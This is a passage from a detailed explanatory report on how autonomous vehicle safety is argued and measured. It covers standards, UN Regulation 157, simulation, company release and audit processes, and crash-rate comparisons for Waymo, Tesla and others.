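The residual risk depends on how often people step out too close. If 1,000 cars each pass 300 parked vans a day and someone steps out too close once in a million passes, the fleet will face about 110 such encounters a year. At one in ten million, it will face about 11. A reviewer should ask for the data behind the rate and for the likely impact speeds.

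### What each standard covers

Engineering standards describe how companies should search for hazards and organise the evidence. None of the five below would be enough on its own for the van case.

| Standard | Current edition | Subject | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Harm from a system that is working as designed |
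| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards that arise without any fault, and foreseeable misuse | Faults, and any figure for acceptable risk |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | What a safety case for an autonomous product must address | Pass or fail driving tests |
| ISO 34502 | First, 2022 | Safety evaluation by scenario | City streets |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, April 2025 | Design, testing and monitoring of Level 3 and 4 systems | Systems that predate it |

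Under ISO 26262, engineers list what could go wrong when a component fails and rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings produce an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous engineering. In the van case, the standard would cover a camera that freezes and keeps sending an old picture. A robotaxi company cannot assume that a driver would notice and brake. The standard does not cover a working camera that cannot see through a van.

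ISO 21448 fills that gap by addressing the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). Engineers look for triggering conditions such as glare or a hidden pedestrian, improve the system, and then search for dangerous scenarios nobody has thought of. The company has to set an acceptance criterion and decide how much testing would show that the car meets it. The standard does not set the criterion's value, so either 90% or the 99% in the van case could comply.

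UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, applies to the safety case as a whole. Its lists of prompts are meant to make a company address a wide range of topics, and they help a reviewer find something the company forgot. However, in the scope statement UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and the lists as non-exhaustive. A company could also address every prompt with weak evidence.

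ISO 34502 sets out how to identify risk factors, turn them into critical scenarios and test the system against them. It sorts the scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, traffic or control of the vehicle. The framework is intended for limited-access highways, so a robotaxi company that cites it for the van case is using it outside its intended scope.

ISO/TS 5083 comes closest to a guide for the whole job, including monitoring after launch. It is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full ISO standard. It also exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, 2025). The exemption covers most robotaxis now on the road. ISO has listed the specification for revision since December 2025.

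None of the five standards sets a pass mark for hazard detection, such as a minimum distance at which a car must recognise a pedestrian or a maximum rate of misses. A certificate of compliance with ISO 26262 therefore doesn't show that the car will detect a person in time. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that companies can no longer make their case for automated driving just by collecting the documents that standards call for, as they used to, and must also explain how each document contributes to safety. The US government's Unified Agenda, its list of planned rules, includes driving tests for automated systems, but only as a request for comment on how to design them.

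### Three meanings of "safe enough"

Most of these standards define safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. No vehicle is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is unreasonable. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies that test automated driving, found no generally effective way to do this, and participants described the problem as unsolved. One participant who used structured safety arguments still found the top-level threshold hard to set, because it may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgment.

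A more measurable criterion is lower overall risk than human drivers, sometimes called a positive risk balance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through an example for a Level 3 system that drives in traffic jams on German highways. It assumes, for illustration, that human drivers in those conditions cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, and the system has to do better on average.

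An average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If human driving kills eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians, a system that kills three occupants and five pedestrians lowers total deaths from ten to eight but more than doubles pedestrian deaths. The choice of baseline also matters, because slow highway traffic is safer per mile than country roads, and a national average would be far too easy a target for a traffic-jam system. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles tie the human baseline to the system's operational design domain (ODD), but that UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 highway systems, does not.

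The remaining yardstick is whether a careful, competent driver would have avoided a particular crash. If so, the system should have avoided it too. A fleet with an excellent average can fail this test if one of its cars makes a mistake that no attentive person would make. A fleet can also pass the test and still have a poor average if its cars often get into situations where a crash is unavoidable. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper from Waymo, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) argue that a company needs to judge both averages and single events. The van case supports them, since the 99% criterion would allow the car to hit a pedestrian whom any careful driver would have avoided.

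### One cut-in under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 turns the careful driver into numbers. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems that may drive at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). The text, published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, gives a formula for a *cut-in*, in which a slower car moves into the lane ahead. The system must avoid a crash if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

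*v* is the difference in speed between the two cars. *TTC* is the time to collision when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane line. The 6 m/s² is a braking limit (about 0.6 g), and the 0.35 seconds allows for delay. The duty applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h (62 mph) and a car doing 70 km/h moves in front of it. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, so the threshold is 8.33 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds. At that speed, 1.04 seconds is a gap of 8.7 metres, about two car lengths. If the gap is larger and the cars crash, the system has failed the requirement.

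An annex to the regulation also describes two models of a competent and careful human, which help to decide which crashes a person could have prevented. The simpler one notices a cut-in when the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. In the same case it responds as follows:

| What the model driver does | Time | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives the risk | 0.40 s | 3.3 m |
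| Reacts | 0.75 s | 6.2 m |
| Builds up to full braking, 0.774 g | 0.60 s | 4.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.80 s | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | About 16.5 m |

The two results give the gap at different moments. If the other car drifts sideways at one metre per second in a lane of ordinary width, it takes about 0.8 seconds to move from the 0.375-metre point to 0.3 metres over the line, and the gap shrinks by about 6.5 metres in that time. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres when the car is 0.3 metres over the line, while the system needs 8.7 metres. In this case the regulation requires slightly more of the system than of the model driver.

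Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the real driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recorded data and let each model respond. The simpler model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events where it reacted, and it crashed in three. It waits the same 1.15 seconds however fast the other car is moving sideways. The other model, which predicts the paths of both cars, never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

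The first result matters more for safety, because a system could pass by matching a modelled driver who is worse than the real ones. The second model errs towards strictness and might label a crash preventable when no person could have prevented it. The sample somewhat favours the humans because it includes only events in which they succeeded, and the researchers recommend adding real crashes.

Regulation 157 requires a system to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed up to the system's maximum. That would have covered the hazard in the San Antonio crash, but the regulation doesn't apply to BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. The regulation's specific tests don't cover the van case either, because they require the car to avoid a crossing pedestrian at up to 60 km/h only if the pedestrian is "unobstructed". For a hidden pedestrian, the regulation imposes only a general duty not to cause foreseeable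 and preventable collisions, and a company must show by argument that it meets this duty.

The global rules of June 2026 rely even more on argument. They contain no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley. According to UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules depend more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests. This approach suits vehicles that operate in very different places, and it avoids the problem that Olleja and colleagues found with fixed models. It also leaves each authority to decide what counts as a convincing safety case.

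### What makes a simulator credible

Companies depend on simulation because nobody can drive far enough to measure very rare failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) puts the required reliability at around one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Waymo's fleet, which had 4,488 cars in November, would need more than seven years of nonstop driving, and the company would change the software many times in that period.

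A simulator also allows tests that would be too dangerous with real people, but it is hard to show that its results would hold on a street. An annex to UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, sets out principles for judging whether they would. The principles cover what the simulator can represent, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether trained people run it under a controlled process, and whether it suits the particular test.

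For the van case, the company could recreate its 40 track runs in the simulator and compare when the car detects the dummy and where it stops. The real car stopped with 2 feet to spare. If the simulated car detects the dummy 0.1 seconds too early at 20 mph, it stops almost 3 feet sooner, so the simulator can report a safe stop where the real car would hit the dummy. An average error of 0.1 seconds could be acceptable for simulating freeway following but is too large for this test.

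The behaviour of simulated people also needs checking. In a simple replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Olleja and colleagues used this method for their cut-ins, where it works reasonably well for the second or two before a crash. But a pedestrian who sees a car braking may stop, hesitate or run, and a replay cannot show these reactions.

The new global rules require credible simulation too, but the guidance on how to judge it is unfinished. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting that guidance, two months after the rules are due to take effect.

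### Arguing that the tests cover rare events

Many simulated runs are weak evidence by themselves, because the runs may all be similar. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* makes the same objection to miles and hours driven, because the totals do not show which real conditions the tests included. It also finds that most research focuses on generating critical situations and very little considers ordinary driving.

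A stronger argument starts by describing each scenario by its variables. The van case has at least five: the car's speed, the distance to the pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed, the light and the height of the van. Ten values for each make 100,000 combinations. A simulator can run them all, but a 99.5% pass rate means little if most of the combinations rarely occur. The company should weight each one by how often it happens on the streets in question, and report severe failures separately so that common, easy cases do not hide them. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends quantified evidence for broad requirements of this type, because a list of passed tests cannot prove them.

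The company also has to estimate what its list of scenarios leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate does this using the types of event that have turned up only once. If a fleet has logged 50,000 dangerous encounters and ten of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 10 in 50,000, or one in 5,000. Waymo uses a related idea when it tracks how quickly it discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. The estimate holds only for the places and conditions in which the fleet collected its data, so a company that moves from surface streets to freeways has to start the count again.

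A safety case is harder to make when a single learned model drives the car. In older designs, separate programs detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, so an engineer can test each one and find which failed. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may have no list of objects to inspect. After a crash like the one in Philadelphia, investigators might have no record of whether the car had detected the vehicle ahead. Retraining the network to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere, so engineers need to check every earlier result again. Because the network takes in raw images, the simulator has to produce realistic ones.

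*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers reusable argument templates for vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with language to choose driving actions. Its example is SimLingo, a research model. Templates help a company avoid leaving out a claim, but they do not supply the missing evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* concludes that developers cannot give the necessary guarantees unless they design systems to be testable, with consistent and predictable decisions. Companies that use learned models can reply that what matters is behaviour on the road, and that a large, well-chosen set of scenarios measures it however the system works internally. The strength of that reply depends on the quality of the simulator and the choice of scenarios.

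### How Waymo and Aurora decide to launch

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most of its competitors. Favarò and colleagues describe twelve criteria that the company applies to each new release, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and the handling of known software bugs. The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation, and a safety board then decides.

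Besides approving or refusing a release, the board can exclude a condition such as dense fog, release the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. No criterion automatically blocks a release, because Waymo does not think such different risks can be added into one number. The committee weighs them together, so a strong result in one area can offset a poor one in another. Waymo notes that a single event has blocked a deployment.

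Several of the criteria bear on problems that Waymo later had:

| Criterion, published May 2025 | What Waymo checks | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts, against a reference for human behaviour | Child struck in Santa Monica, January 2026 |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops and strandings, against target rates | San Francisco power cut, December 2025 |
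| Rules of the road | Scores for obeying each group of rules, against minimum scores | Illegal pass of an Austin school bus, January 2026 |

Waymo had recognised all three kinds of risk before the events. That counts in favour of its list of risks, but it does not show whether its targets were strict enough, since any target above zero permits some failures. The paper omits the targets, with the stated reason that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure.

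Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, planned its launch around finishing its safety case. Aurora's *Preparing for Driverless Operations* reports an "Autonomy Readiness Measure" of 97% at the end of October 2024. The figure measures progress towards completing the case, not the probability of safe driving, and the last 3% could contain the hardest claims. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company closed the case before driverless operations began and released a safety report describing where the trucks operate. Completing the case before launch is a clear rule, but its strength depends on who decides that a claim is closed.

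### When the company marks its own work

In both companies, employees write the safety case, choose the targets and judge whether the vehicle meets them. Outsiders usually see only a summary. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, has demanded rigorous oversight in place of "unverified assurances from industry". In Fox 7 Austin's *Federal government examines safety of Tesla Cybercabs*, Damian Valles, an engineering professor at Texas State University, said that an oversight agency should certify such vehicles before they go into service.

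Companies reasonably argue that they should write their own safety cases because nobody else knows the system well enough. At Waymo, a team separate from the staff who run the evaluations writes the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Those people still work for Waymo, so the company has also used outside auditors. Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had examined how it manages its safety case, through documents and interviews, and found that it followed an industry best practice and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit covered only the process, and a company can manage its safety case well but still choose a lenient safety target.

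Aurora's audit examined the content in more depth. Edge Case, a safety engineering firm, spent three months reviewing the structure of the whole case and a sample of its claims, and in June 2026 it concluded that the case was well structured and actively maintained. Edge Case chose the sample itself, which matters because a company that picks its own sample can avoid the weak parts of its case. But Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case discloses this and states that Urmson does not select projects or influence reports. It has also worked with the truck developer Torc, and Torc (2025), the company's announcement, describes the assessments as a way to improve the case as well as check it. An assessor that advises its clients and depends on their fees has an incentive to be lenient, even if it resists that incentive.

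Some of the criteria for these audits come from the industry. TÜV SÜD and Edge Case both used guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers within SAE's industry consortium. In July 2026 NHTSA chose the same SAE body as its partner in a three-year, $5 million project to develop a national performance standard. According to the summary of *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, objects to industry standards that are written in private and then shape federal rules. But developers hold most of the data that a useful standard needs, and their participation is less of a problem if outsiders can see the drafts and the reasons for each threshold.

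Secrecy is the easiest objection to answer. Companies fear that disclosing a full safety case would give competitors their designs and attackers a list of weaknesses. Regulation 157 lets the manufacturer keep its confidential analysis on its own premises, where the approval authority can inspect it. The authority must also make spot checks and tests to check that the argument is strong enough and that the manufacturer does what the documents describe. A US city or state could ask for similar access as a condition of cooperation. It could also ask for the targets, which reveal little about how the software works.

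A reviewer who gets access should first check the software version. Waymo approves a specific configuration of its vehicle and software for a specific use, so an audit from 2025 does not cover a release from November 2026.

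## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

A safety case predicts how safely a vehicle will drive, and its crash record later tests that prediction. Companies usually compare this record with that of human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes, and Tesla executives have called Full Self-Driving up to ten times safer. The same crashes can produce very different figures, depending on which ones a company counts and which human drivers it uses as the benchmark.

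### How to build a comparison

1. Choose an outcome. Deaths matter most, but they are rare. Minor bumps are common, but people often don't report them. Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are the usual compromise.
2. Count the miles, and make sure that they match the crashes in dates, places and mode of driving.
3. Choose a human benchmark from the same kinds of road in the same cities.
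4. Correct for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone.
5. Compute the range of rates that chance alone could explain.

Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. The rate for human drivers on comparable streets is roughly 2.56 per million miles in police records, or 3.77 after dividing by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is 82% lower than that adjusted figure. A count of 183 can vary by chance by about 27 either way (twice its square root), so the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%.

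The units have to match as well. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the higher figure is the right benchmark. Measured against the lower one, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous.

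*Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), from the trade blog EVXL, shows how much the comparison depends on the benchmark. It compares the robotaxis' crashes, all in cars with a safety monitor on board, with several human averages. The table adds a row for police-reported crashes counted by vehicle, using the 2022 totals.

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla robotaxis' crash rate |
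|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | More than 8 times higher |
| Police-reported crashes, counted by vehicle | 304,000 | 5 times higher |
| Tesla's figure, including minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times higher |
| EVXL's estimate, including unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times higher |

None of these figures is a sound measure of danger, because the robotaxi count includes bumps at walking pace that no human driver would report. They do suggest that the monitored cars were no better than people at avoiding minor contact.

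### What a clean record can prove

If crashes of some kind happen at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with no such crashes in *n* miles can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below

3 / n

The US death rate was about 1.1 per 100 million miles in NHTSA's early estimates for 2025. To show that it is no worse than this, a fleet needs 3 / 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles without a death. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached 275 million in 2016 from a nearly identical death rate. Each death raises the requirement:

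| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 572 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. A fleet that was actually 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

### Tesla's driverless miles

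Tesla's robotaxi safety report covers 3.11 million miles driven without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the report lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit, and it estimates how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives the chance that drivers with average crash rates would also have had none. The row for deaths uses the national rate.

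| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Chance that they would also have none |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 2% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% |
| Death | 0.03 | 97% |

If the counts are right, the first two rows are real evidence. The 3/n formula gives an injury rate below 0.96 per million miles, about a third of Tesla's figure for human drivers. The last two rows provide almost no evidence, because the same formula allows up to 96 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 90 times the national rate.

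Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It therefore leaves out a crash in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. The occupant of the vehicle that hit the SUV went to hospital. Adding that crash would raise the upper bound to about 1.5 per million miles, still half of Tesla's figure for human drivers. An assessor should also ask whether the 9.1 expected crashes follow the same first-contact rule. If they don't, and human drivers made the first contact in about half of their injury crashes, the comparable expected number is about 4.5. Tesla's count of zero would then imply a rate at least a third lower than that of human drivers.

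The 3.11 million miles also exclude driving with a safety monitor and driving by test Cybercabs that have steering wheels, as AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) points out. It is correct to exclude monitored miles from a claim about driverless cars if the crashes during those miles are excluded as well, but the excluded crashes are still informative. Motorhead counted 19 crashes with monitors on board, two of which injured someone. Tesla reports its test Cybercabs as Level 2 vehicles because a person sits behind the wheel, so crashes of the same model are split between two federal files. In September 2026 these test cars had four crashes, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia and two that caused minor injuries.

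The driverless cars' good injury record on slow streets is also a poor guide to how safe they would be at 65 mph. The median speed before impact across all 43 robotaxi reports was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway.

Monthly crash counts are misleading because the fleet is growing so quickly. Motorhead found three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and more than 1 million more in the next 18 days, so the number of crashes would have risen even if they had driven equally well throughout. Tesla's later total of 10 million miles is not suitable for the formula because, as Kothari noted, it may include supervised driving. Using it would cut the upper bound to a third of its value.

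### Waymo's results

Waymo has the largest record of driverless driving and publishes the underlying crash list. Its latest figures, released on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles in five areas through June. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
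| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The company counts every crash regardless of fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its car. It takes its crash data from its mandatory reports to NHTSA and the human benchmark from state police records and traffic counts, leaving out freeways. It then weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts.

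With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo treats a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by publication. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

The gains differ greatly by type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
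|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were at intersections, where human drivers run red lights and misjudge gaps. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. A careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can also provoke a rear-end crash. The totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo was hit from those in which it hit someone, so an assessor should ask for separate figures.

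### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's injury rate is similar in every city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles is therefore due more to the human benchmarks than to how the cars drove.

Correcting for under-reporting also raises the estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%, and the number avoided from about 510 to 841. Waymo's announcement that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries was too firm, because the number depends on a national estimate of unreported crashes. The main finding is more robust, since Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones even if the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be.

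Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, because the public traffic counts are annual averages. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, since none of Waymo's five areas gets much. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars, so it is suitable for judging whether replacing today's driving with Waymo's would reduce harm, but it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

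Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. The rule is consistent, but it excludes crashes that a Waymo may have contributed to without contact, such as when it stops in a live lane and the two cars behind it collide with each other. To find these crashes, an assessor needs the individual reports, which can include them when someone alleges that the Waymo contributed.

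The results don't cover freeways, where Waymo had too few miles for a comparison. They also pool every software version since the driverless service began. Pooling matters less than it otherwise would because more than half of the miles are newer than the 127 million in the results that Fortune quoted in February. A bad new release could still go unnoticed for a while. In its first 3 million miles, a release that doubled the injury rate would cause about four injury crashes instead of two, but at the old rate, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven. A doubling of the serious injury rate would take far longer to detect.

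Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Its total is close to the 273 million miles in the formula, but the formula applies only to a record without deaths. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car was killed. Nobody suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include his death.

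### What outsiders confirm and dispute

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of 3.8 million miles, which found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims at all. Zero claims over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles, so it did not show that Waymo had eliminated them. A larger study of 25 million miles gave firmer results:

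| Comparison group | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% | 92% |
| Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

Newer cars with better brakes and sensors don't fully explain Waymo's lower claim rate, as the second row shows. Newer human-driven cars have fewer claims, but the difference is small compared with the gap between either group and Waymo.

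These checks are only partly independent, since Waymo employees co-wrote the first insurance study and wrote the journal papers that set out the crash method. The journals' reviewers examined the method, and anyone can repeat the calculation because Waymo publishes the miles, the federal report number of each crash and the benchmark rates. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, has praised Waymo's openness, though he did not assess the results in that statement.

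David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative is more sceptical, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. He is right about crashes of all severities taken together, because there is no reliable human figure for minor scrapes. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. His doubt is harder to justify for injuries on city streets, where the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase Waymo's advantage.

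Chinese operators have published much less. In 2025 Baidu reported about one airbag deployment for every 10 million kilometres that its Apollo Go cars drove, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 per million miles counting airbags in any vehicle in the crash and 0.05 counting only those in its own cars, so Baidu's rate could be better or worse than Waymo's depending on which airbags it includes. Baidu's figure cannot support a comparison with human drivers without crash records that outsiders can inspect and a benchmark from Chinese streets.

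### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) describe the driver and the software together. The company claims about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026), Reuters found in May 2026 that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed but compared them with a much broader set of American crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal then asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the claims or requested the data behind them.

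Carscoops says the broader set includes fender benders, but Tesla describes its benchmark as crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. If Tesla's description is right, the mismatch is smaller than Carscoops suggests. Some mismatch remains, because a car can need towing after a crash that didn't trigger its airbags.

Markey's office has also objected that the comparison fleet is older. In the insurance study, newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than all cars. A similar effect on major collisions would reduce a ninefold advantage to between sevenfold and eightfold. The criticism is therefore fair but probably minor, and the definition of a crash deserves more attention.

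The federal crash sample does not divide crashes between highways and other roads in the way Tesla's data do, so Tesla split the national crash rate in the proportions it sees among manually driven Teslas. Its "U.S. average" for highways therefore depends partly on Tesla's own data and assumes that crashes nationally divide between road types in the same proportions.

Tesla prefers to compare Full Self-Driving with Teslas that people drive manually. This is the better comparison because it removes the differences in vehicle age and in how the cars record crashes. But drivers choose when to turn the software on, and they may take over when the road gets difficult. A takeover just before impact could also move a crash from one group to the other. An assessor should ask how many seconds before a crash the software must have been active for Tesla to count it as a Full Self-Driving crash. The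 federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

Motorhead argues that Tesla's crash record is getting worse. Tesla's reported driver assistance crashes with airbag deployments rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times the number a year earlier. City driving, where crashes are more frequent, grew from 36% to 42% of Full Self-Driving miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports, but this shift can explain little of the increase. Even if every crash happened in the city, it would raise the overall rate by only 17%. Growth in total miles explains more, though Motorhead says crashes have grown faster than miles. The comparison is rough because the crash count covers all of Tesla's driver assistance, including Autopilot, while the mileage share covers only Full Self-Driving.

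Regulators can be given overstated averages. After the Dutch authority approved the system, a Tesla policy manager wrote to Swedish officials that it could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. According to Carscoops, the figures assume that Teslas using the software replace every vehicle in the United States. If the 32,000 is an annual figure, it implies eliminating about four-fifths of American road deaths, which a comparison of major collisions cannot establish. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

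### The Standing General Order

Most of the American crash counts above come from reports required by NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which covers crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems. The reporting threshold depends on the type of system. Waymo, which operates automated driving systems, says it must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A Level 2 crash is reportable only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a person such as a pedestrian or cyclist, deployed an airbag or led to a tow.

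Changes to the reporting rules complicate comparisons between years. Until June 2025, carmakers had one day to report a Level 2 crash that involved a death, a hospital visit or a pedestrian or cyclist. They now have five days for all reportable Level 2 crashes. The amendment that changed the deadline also removed the postcode from the form, which made it harder to match crashes to neighbourhoods, but NHTSA restored it in September 2025.

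The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so no one can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. The NTSB examined the Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025 and found that Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine other carmakers had each filed fewer than ten.

Tesla's share does not mean that its cars are 70 times as dangerous as Ford's, because Tesla owners probably drive more miles with the automation on, and Tesla's cars report crashes automatically over a data link (*telematics*), which was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports. Ford's data link did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, so the company relied mostly on reports from drivers and their representatives. It learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later,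 when NTSB investigators called. The Philadelphia car had automatically phoned 911, but the data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

More than half of 2023 models from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, had lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which together make up a Level 2 system. A handful of crash reports per company is implausibly low for that many cars, and the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes. A carmaker with few reports may have safe cars, or it may not know when they crash. Before comparing carmakers, an assessor should ask each one how it learns of crashes.

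Tesla files many crash reports, but Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that the company redacts the description in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Lambert identifies some of the fatal crashes by converting the recorded time to local time, then matching the time, city and vehicle to news reports. Without the software version, outsiders cannot tell whether a crash involved the current software or a release that Tesla replaced years ago.

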